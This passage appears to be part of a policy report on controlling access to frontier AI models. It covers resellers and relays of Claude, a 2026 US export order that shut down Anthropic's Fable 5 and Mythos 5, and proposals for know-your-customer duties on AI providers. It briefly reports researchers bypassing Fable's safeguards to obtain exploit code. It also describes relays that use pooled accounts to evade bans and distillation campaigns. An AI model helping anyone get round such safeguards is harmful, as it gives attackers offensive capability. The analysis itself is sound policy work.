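| Accounts | Its own, under its real name | A pool of accounts in other people's names |
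| What the provider knows | That the business serves other people | Nothing, until the traffic gives the relay away |
| Price | Enough to cover what it pays the provider | Often far below the provider's own |
| Response to a question about one user | It can identify the user and close the account | It has reason to ignore the question or lie |
| Effect of a ban | It loses its product | It buys more accounts |

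An aggregator sells access to many developers' models through one connection, and technically it works much like a relay. Qian contrasts relays with OpenRouter, an American aggregator, and says legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under transparent agreements with model developers. An agreement gives the developer someone to question, but it does not prove that the aggregator checks its users well.

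Some businesses have features of both columns. Exodus sold a genuine product under its own name while its staff helped users in Iran get around another company's block. The life-science platform that Anthropic investigated in 2026 offered researchers a real service but obtained Claude through resellers. In such cases the provider learns little from a genuine company registration and more from reporting a prohibited user to the business and watching what happens. A careless wrapper has good reason to close the account. If the same work soon returns under another customer's name, the wrapper is either easy to fool or helping the user. Danske's Estonian branch gave this kind of help when it kept serving the owner of a company that its US bank had rejected.

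The distinction between a wrapper and a relay matters most for the wrapper's permitted customers. Suppose a wrapper has 10,000 customers and 20 of them are in prohibited groups. If Anthropic bans the wrapper, the 9,980 permitted customers lose the product, and the other 20 can sign up with a competitor. If the wrapper can identify the 20 and is willing to remove them, Anthropic can keep the account open and require better checks. Nearly all the customers of a relay in China are breaking Anthropic's terms, so banning it does much less harm to people entitled to use Claude.

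## The June 2026 order to exclude foreign nationals

A wrapper that knows its customers can remove the prohibited ones and keep the rest. In June 2026, a US export-control order required Anthropic to do something similar based on nationality, but Anthropic could not do it.

### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12.

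Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

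The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

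The lack of a real-time check explains why Fable was closed on the first evening better than it explains why Fable stayed closed for the next two weeks. Anthropic was already asking some users for identity documents, so it could in principle have reopened Fable to individuals who showed a US passport. It didn't explain in either of its statements why it didn't try this. It may have expected a quick settlement, since it called the order a misunderstanding. A passport check would also have done little for its business customers.

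### What proves that someone is not foreign

The order excluded people based on legal status, which a provider often can't learn from a network address or from a passport and selfie. It also covered destinations abroad, so an American using Fable from Paris was apparently excluded too. To serve only permitted users, Anthropic would have had to check both nationality and location.

US export rules do not count US citizens, lawful permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum as foreign persons. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence could therefore have used Fable in California, while a Chinese colleague on a work visa could not.

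| What the user shows | What it establishes | What the provider still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| US passport | US citizenship | Whether someone else will use the account |
| Permanent resident card | Permanent residence | Whether the holder has since lost that status |
| Foreign passport | Citizenship of another country | Whether the holder is also a US citizen or permanent resident |
| Ordinary US driving licence | Name, face and usually an address | Citizenship and immigration status |
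| US birth certificate | Usually, citizenship | Whether it belongs to the person showing it, since it has no photograph |

Even a good check would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. If a million foreign nationals had tried to use the models and a hurried check had stopped 99 percent of them, the other 10,000 would have got through, and each could have counted as a violation.

Company accounts are harder still. Suppose a firm in San Jose has 40 engineers, five of them Canadians without US residence, and all 40 use a tool that sends requests through one API key. Anthropic can't tell which engineer asked a question, so it would have to close the account or trust the firm to exclude the five. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, companies might also need controls on autonomous agents and any internal system that passes data to a restricted model.

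The definition of a foreign person also includes companies incorporated outside the United States, so an American working for a British company could have qualified for access as an individual and still lost access through the company's account.

The shutdown resembles de-risking by banks that leave whole regions. In both cases, honest customers lose a service because a company can't tell them apart from those it is trying to exclude. But the banks that left the Baltic region made their own judgement about profit and risk, while Anthropic acted within hours under threat of prosecution and turned away even the people the order allowed it to serve. When a company can't tell whom a rule excludes, refusing everyone may be the only safe way to comply.

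### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and government agencies "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff.

After this change, Anthropic no longer had to determine each user's nationality, which it couldn't do, and only had to check whether the user's employer was on a list. Oddly, a Russian citizen employed by an approved company could use Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, while an American member of the public still couldn't use Fable. The government was evidently willing to rely on approved employers to supervise staff of any nationality.

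Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. None of the published terms required Anthropic to check nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

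Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fable returned on July 1, but customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, usually about specific buyers rather than foreign nationals in general.

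He cited two legal powers. One covers military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, which makes it an awkward basis for excluding Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with the second power.

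According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. He was describing the usual practice for "is informed" letters, so his answer doesn't settle whether the second power has its own requirements.

Both powers also require an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on its servers and only the answer is sent to Toronto. To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, the government needed the "deemed export" rule, under which showing a controlled blueprint to a French engineer in Boston can count as exporting it to France. But that rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code.

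Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from Fable as a release of Fable, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its earlier position on remote software use, which Mayer Brown traces to three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, also weakens the government's case.

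The essay expects the government to reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The campaigns against Claude partly support this, but they took millions of exchanges, and one person asking for help with a spreadsheet extracts almost nothing. The rules also set a precedent against this argument, because they exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

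A better argument for the government is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable wrote instructions for a controlled cyberweapon, sending them to a foreign national could be a release even if no one copied the model. This theory would also cover customers, because an American engineer who forwarded such an answer to a Canadian colleague might be exporting it.

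However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the models could help to build. Most answers have nothing to do with weapons, so to justify a complete ban under this theory, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones.

The two sides disagreed about this. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. IAPP reported that a White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis to fear that foreign military intelligence would misuse them.

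Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. Every other model it tested could reproduce the exploit code in Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. If the tests are accurate, blocking Fable kept very little from a foreign intelligence service.

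Nationality was also a poor predictor of who might misuse the bypass. An American criminal could have used it just as well, and a foreign spy could have used an account in an American's name. The government's best defense is that it believed the problem was urgent and it could use export law the same day.

### The exception for published material and the lawsuit

Export rules generally do not cover software that is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this exception a "plausible out" for Anthropic, since anyone in a supported country could use Fable. The exception fits Mythos poorly because only selected partners could use that model.

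The exception is also hard to combine with Anthropic's other defence, that users never receive the model when they ask it a question. If that is true, then offering the model to the public through a website arguably doesn't publish it either. Anthropic would need only one of the two arguments to succeed, but a court that accepted this defence might well reject the exception.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order on June 23 in a federal court in Washington. Anthropic did not sue. Legion, a San Jose company, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers and that the models are "informational materials", which the main US sanctions statute protects from some controls. The second argument may be of limited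 use, because Lutnick relied on a different statute.

The controls ended a week later, so Legion had much less to ask a court for. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether the order was lawful, and the government has not conceded that it was unlawful. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. A provider planning its customer checks therefore has to allow for a similar order, even though the legal basis is doubtful.

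### What the shutdown cost

Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" in its complaint, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion wrote this to persuade a judge to act quickly, and it could still use Anthropic's older models. But because the shutdown did not distinguish between American and foreign users, Legion's American staff lost Fable along with the Canadians.

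The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. Rozenshtein warned that cutting off safety testers and Anthropic's own foreign researchers could slow down fixing the bypass.

Some effects outlasted the order. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic passes those requests to an older model. Investors also had to consider that the government might switch off a product again. The forecaster FutureSearch used a model to estimate that lifting the ban raised its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion.

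### Whether the order sent customers to Chinese models

Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch". A foreign company that fears being cut off can use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone is running on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

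Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see American AI as a risk. They report that the Chinese developer Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as available across borders. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Z.AI must have trained its model well before June 12, so the order can explain how the company promoted the model but not why it developed it.

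They also cite OpenRouter, the American aggregator, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June, so it is poor evidence of the order's effect.

OpenRouter's weekly traffic in June is more useful. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 percent in the week of the Fable release to 17.6 percent in the last week of the month, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. But total traffic grew from about 29 trillion tokens to 32 trillion, so Anthropic's traffic fell only from about 6.0 trillion to 5.6 trillion. GLM gained about 2.1 trillion, roughly five times what Anthropic lost, so most of its growth can't have been traffic that Anthropic lost over those weeks. A new model also attracts people who want to try it, and OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily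 than a bank that has built its systems around Claude.

Price is another explanation. After Fable returned, it brought in just 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue from business customers, much less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8, according to data on 70,000 businesses from the financial technology company Ramp, reported by Gizmodo. Many businesses were evidently still paying Anthropic but content with a cheaper model. Some may have avoided Fable because they feared another shutdown, but the spending data can't separate that motive from price.

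The long-term effect could still be larger than the June figures show, since governments and big companies take months or years to change suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that keeping a dangerous model from a hostile state could be worth some lost business. That argument is weaker if the customers who leave include those the government worries about. A person who runs Kimi or GLM on their own computer has no account for anyone to verify, and no provider sees their prompts.

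## Proposals to give AI providers bank-like duties

US law requires banks to verify their customers' identities, but model providers mostly decide for themselves whom to check. The first proposals to change that, in 2023, applied to companies that rent out computing power, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and few companies own that many. Later proposals concern access to finished models. Most of these would punish relays and Chinese developers but would not require providers to identify their users.

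### Customer checks for rented computing

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Under their scheme, cloud companies would verify any customer that rented enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the US government. Smaller customers would face no new checks, and the government would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim thought the scheme would be more precise than controlling chip sales, partly because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time.

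In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, would have required US cloud infrastructure companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The rule covered renting servers, not querying models, but it could have affected relays indirectly. Team Cymru found hundreds of relays on rented US servers, and the companies renting them out would have had to identify the operators. Neither this rule nor Egan and Heim's scheme appears to have become law.

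BIS has since attached customer checks to chip exports. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop prohibited parties from using them remotely. BIS therefore relies on the buyer to check its own customers, as the US banks relied on Danske's Estonian branch.

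The data-centre rule of November 19, 2026 puts more of the work on chip suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement applies once a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the amount in 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Suppliers therefore have reason to ask who a data centre's customers are and where their ultimate parent companies are based. This is close to what Egan and Heim wanted, but the rule works through chip licences and does not require regular reports on customers.

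### Two bills on remote access and distillation

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote use of controlled technology. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects that power to cover requests to AI models as well as rented hardware (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). BIS would still have to write rules to exercise it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, 2026. The bill would require the State Department to regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the companies behind them. A government committee would then have to decide whether each company belonged on the Entity List, and the president could block its property. In June, CNAS was still urging Congress to pass both bills. As CNAS describes them, neither would directly require providers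 to identify their users, although a published list would give providers more names to screen.

### Blacklists, sanctions and prosecution

Ibrahim Dagher, Kevin Xiao and Tal Feldman (2026) argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that resellers are illegally selling China access to American models and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. Whether a sale breaks the law or only the provider's terms depends largely on how the reseller got its accounts. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud or a breach of computer fraud law, and that handling the payments could be money laundering.

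Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* advises against starting with prosecution, because US courts would struggle to enforce an indictment against someone in China. CNAS sees more promise in pursuing relays outside China. Its scan of the internet suggested Hong Kong and Singapore are major relay hubs, and it wants the United States to ask the authorities there for help. It also wants FinCEN to warn banks about relays so they could use their customer checks to find the operators' accounts.

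The most common recommendation is adding companies to the Entity List. CNAS would add relay operators, along with foreign aggregators that have carried distillation traffic and lack adequate KYC checks. Just Security would start with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also suggests listing the developers (*AI Distillation Attacks*).

CNAS acknowledges that BIS did not treat a model's answers as a controlled item, so a provider might still lawfully serve a listed relay. Ten days after CNAS published this, BIS took a different position in its June order, which it then withdrew. Z.AI's history also suggests that a listing does little to limit access to models. BIS listed the company in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, for advancing China's military modernisation, but Anthropic still caught it collecting Claude's reasoning in 2026.

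Listed companies can also set up new subsidiaries. BIS wrote an Affiliates Rule in 2025 that would extend Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, but suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. BIS has since extended the suspension from November 2026 to January 10, 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

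CNAS and Just Security both propose a new order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most US sanctions. CNAS would put relay operators on the SDN List first and bar US companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. It would add the developers to the SDN List only if they kept distilling. Just Security would also block executives and engineers who took part.

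IAPS prefers a 2022 law against trade-secret theft, which the government first used in February 2026. It covers people who gave "significant financial, material, or technological support" to a theft, and these could include relay operators. But IAPS accepts that treating a model's answers as a trade secret would be a novel interpretation, and Just Security ranks this law lower for that reason.

These proposals contain little discussion of how sanctions on a relay would affect providers. The operator's name would be on the SDN List, but its accounts would be in other people's names, so screening would not find them. Liability under sanctions law is strict, so a provider could owe a penalty even if it served the relay unknowingly. A listing would therefore give providers a financial reason to look for relays by means other than name screening.

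### The Treasury's threat and what followed

On July 21, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft from American companies. He added that "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Moonshot had unveiled its Kimi K3 model days earlier. By July 23, a White House official had accused Moonshot of building it by distilling US models and using banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, *White House*, 2026).

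In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed such statements to American anxiety about China's progress. The article also cited a Reuters report that the two countries planned to hold AI talks in September.

The government repeated its accusations in advisory AA26-251A that month, but does not appear to have published findings from the Treasury's examination or sanctioned any Chinese developer over distillation. The Treasury's next major step was the November data-centre rule, which it wrote with the National Security Council, according to BIS. The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything.

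The rule may still have a larger effect than the threatened sanctions. The Business Times reported that Moonshot usually has a major release every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributed the developers' troubles to restrictions by both American AI companies and the U.S. government.

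The main proposals and rules compare as follows.

| Measure | Who must check whom | What they report | Who is liable | Evasion it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Cloud companies check their largest computing customers | High-risk customers | Cloud companies | Hidden training on rented chips |
| BIS's 2024 cloud proposal | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers check customers | Foreigners training large models | Cloud companies and resellers | Relays on rented US servers |
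| November 2026 rule | Chip suppliers check data centres and their customers | Details in licence applications | Whoever supplies or transfers the chips | Subsidiaries that rent chips abroad |
| Entity List | Exporters screen their customers | No regular reports | Exporters | Chip purchases, and possibly model access if the law changes |
| IEEPA sanctions | US companies and citizens screen everyone they deal with | Blocked property and rejected deals | Anyone who deals with a blocked party, even unknowingly | Named relays and the companies they own |
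| Prosecution | Investigators trace operators | No regular reports | The operators | Relays that use stolen cards or keys |

### A due diligence scheme for resellers

The CNAS recommendation closest to a bank's duties is to check new intermediaries more carefully if they resemble a listed one, for instance because they share staff or payment channels. A fuller scheme could borrow from correspondent banking. Before giving a reseller any access, the provider would verify the reseller and its owners, and ask where its customers are, how much they will use and whether any of them resell access. Section 312 requires a similar question about nested accounts only for certain foreign banks.

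Each request would then carry a code for the end customer, the country where its ultimate parent is based, and the name of any second reseller in between. The reseller would keep the customers' names and would have to supply the name behind a code within, say, two working days. Anthropic's User Profiles feature can already carry some of these details, but a reseller can leave important ones blank.

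The provider would also have a right to audit the reseller's customer files. If 5 percent of the files were false or missing, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). One bad file could be a mistake, so finding one should lead to a larger sample before any penalty.

An audit can't expose a false file that looks perfect, so the provider would also make test purchases. A reseller that wrongly accepted one in five prohibited customers would have an 89 percent chance of accepting at least one of ten testers (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The provider could then compare what a tester told the reseller with the details sent with the tester's requests. If the tester named a parent company in Beijing but the request listed one in Singapore, the reseller probably changed it. Resellers could agree to such tests in their contracts, which would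 avoid some of the ethical problems that Findley and colleagues faced.

A provider that dropped a reseller for lying would tell other providers, so that the reseller could not move on as Danske did. CNAS proposes an industry forum, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material, in which companies would share hashes of suspicious signals. Matching hashes from two companies would suggest they were dealing with the same campaign.

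Finally, the scheme would need fixed consequences, which Deutsche Bank lacked when it kept Danske's branch as a client. If a question went unanswered, one customer's code would be suspended. A reseller that failed an audit could not add customers, and one proven to have lied would lose its access.

### A relay, a subsidiary and a stolen key

| | Relay with pooled accounts | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Honest customer's stolen key |
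|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks | Miss it if its identities are convincing | Catch it if it answers honestly | Find nothing wrong |
| Customer codes | Absent, because the relay poses as ordinary users | Give the parent's country | Point to the victim |
| Audits | Help only if it buys from an authorised reseller | Can expose an incomplete file | Find nothing wrong |
| Test purchases | Can expose its accounts | Show whether the reseller accepts such companies | Can expose the key if a relay is using it |
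| Shared reports | Help other providers recognise it | Help if it changes reseller | Help trace the thief's other keys |

The scheme's paperwork is almost useless against relays, whose operators never tell the provider that they are reselling access. Test purchases are more useful. The provider can buy access from a relay, send harmless requests with distinctive wording, and search its own traffic for that wording to see which accounts sent the requests.

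Suppose a relay has 200 accounts and picks one at random for each request. After 600 test requests, the provider could expect to find about 190 of the accounts (200 × (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰)). In the earlier example, a relay had to keep an account for three days to recover its cost, so the provider would have to repeat the tests every couple of days. A real relay would not choose accounts so evenly, and an operator who suspected a test could avoid using some accounts for those requests. But providers can run these tests without a new law or the relay's cooperation.

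The scheme works best against the Singapore subsidiary, particularly if it trades openly under its parent's name, as Ant Group's overseas business does. The reseller would ask about the ultimate parent, and the provider would receive the answer with every request. The scheme would not have caught ByteDance's engineers, who held personal subscriptions, or an independent Singaporean firm working for a client in Beijing.

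A stolen key gets past nearly every bank-like check, because the customer and the reseller are honest and the documents are genuine. The provider's best chance of catching the theft is to notice a change in how the key is used. If a design firm in Ohio usually sends 2,000 requests on a weekday and its key is used for 40,000 overnight, the provider can ask the firm about it, as a bank would ask about an unexpected payment. The provider should cancel the key but keep the customer's account open, and should be careful about what it reports to others. Otherwise the victim of the theft could lose access to every major model.

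### Reach, privacy and competition law

A US provider has little power over a foreign reseller beyond cutting it off. That is a serious threat to an authorised reseller in Singapore, whose business depends on access. It matters less to a relay, and CNAS found one that openly lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Sanctions or arrests could be a stronger deterrent, but CNAS notes that relay operators can start again under new company names.

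Privacy is a better reason to limit the scheme. Customer codes would let a provider follow one person's requests over time, and a court could order the reseller to name that person. Leaving the names with the reseller means fewer companies hold them. Hashes offer limited protection. Unless the companies add a secret key to the calculation, anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one the same way and look for a match.

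Cloud providers also promise customers privacy in their contracts. Amazon promises Bedrock customers that it will not share their requests or the answers with model developers, according to CNAS. Sharing a customer code need not break that promise because the code contains none of the text, but a developer that wanted to read suspicious requests would need a different contract.

Sharing between providers raises legal questions because the Stored Communications Act restricts what companies may disclose about their customers. The Act has an exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property, but nobody has settled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to confirm that companies may share network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, as long as they do not share the text itself.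 Sharing hashed prompts would catch less than CNAS implies, because changing one word normally changes the whole hash, and the campaigns against Claude used tens of thousands of variations.

The other question is antitrust, because a customer might accuse competing providers of an unlawful boycott if they agreed to refuse it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and CNAS wants similar guidance for distillation. Such guidance would be easier to defend if companies shared only evidence and each decided for itself what to do. Separate decisions would also protect customers, because one provider's mistake would not automatically shut them out everywhere.

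Small companies would find the scheme hardest to afford. If checking a customer cost $2, a wrapper with 10,000 customers would spend $20,000 to check them all. Checking only the 2 percent who used the model most would cost $400. Such a threshold makes sense only against bulk extraction, and it would still miss a campaign like Moonshot's, which spread its requests thinly over many accounts. IAPS suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a defence framework for companies without the expertise to design their own defences.

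### Substitutes, demand and legal authority

A customer who fails a check can download an open-weight model instead. Many people in the relay market pay for Claude when they could use a Chinese model, which suggests that they do not consider these alternatives good enough. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed leading US models by about seven months on average since 2023. If that still holds, denying someone a dangerous capability may delay them by only months. SiliconANGLE described Kimi K3 as matching the best American models, so the gap may have narrowed.

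Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, objects more broadly to blacklists and sanctions, arguing that when US controls make foreign chips scarce, Chinese companies depend more on government subsidies for computing. This gives them more reason to serve the state's aims and acquire abilities from any source, including distillation. One Beijing development zone, for example, repays 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not.

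Sun accepts that enforcement can deter particular acts, and that this cycle would break down if Chinese chips were too weak to train competitive models. Moonshot's expected delays suggest that the chips may be too weak for some developers. The argument also applies less to ordinary relay customers, who mostly want cheap help with their work.

The proposals also rest on uncertain legal authority. CNAS first argues that an IEEPA order would let the government stop US companies from serving named relays and developers, whereas the Entity List might not. It later says that neither could fully do this unless Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act. The first statement seems more accurate, since IEEPA sanctions routinely prohibit services. But a sanctioned company could repeat Legion LegalTech's argument about "informational materials", which is more relevant here because IEEPA is the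 law that protects such materials.

It is also unclear which prohibition a duty to check resellers would enforce. Banks look for customers whom the law requires them to refuse. Usually, only Anthropic's terms bar a Singapore subsidiary with an unlisted Chinese parent from using Claude. Congress could require providers to look for blocked people and users in embargoed territories, but it would be odd to penalise Anthropic for failing to enforce a restriction it could drop at any time. To cover the subsidiary, Congress would first have to make it illegal to sell such companies access to models.

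Even without a new law, a provider could write most of the scheme into its contracts with authorised resellers, but resellers might then prefer a competitor with fewer requirements. A common legal standard would remove that advantage for US competitors but not for developers in other countries.
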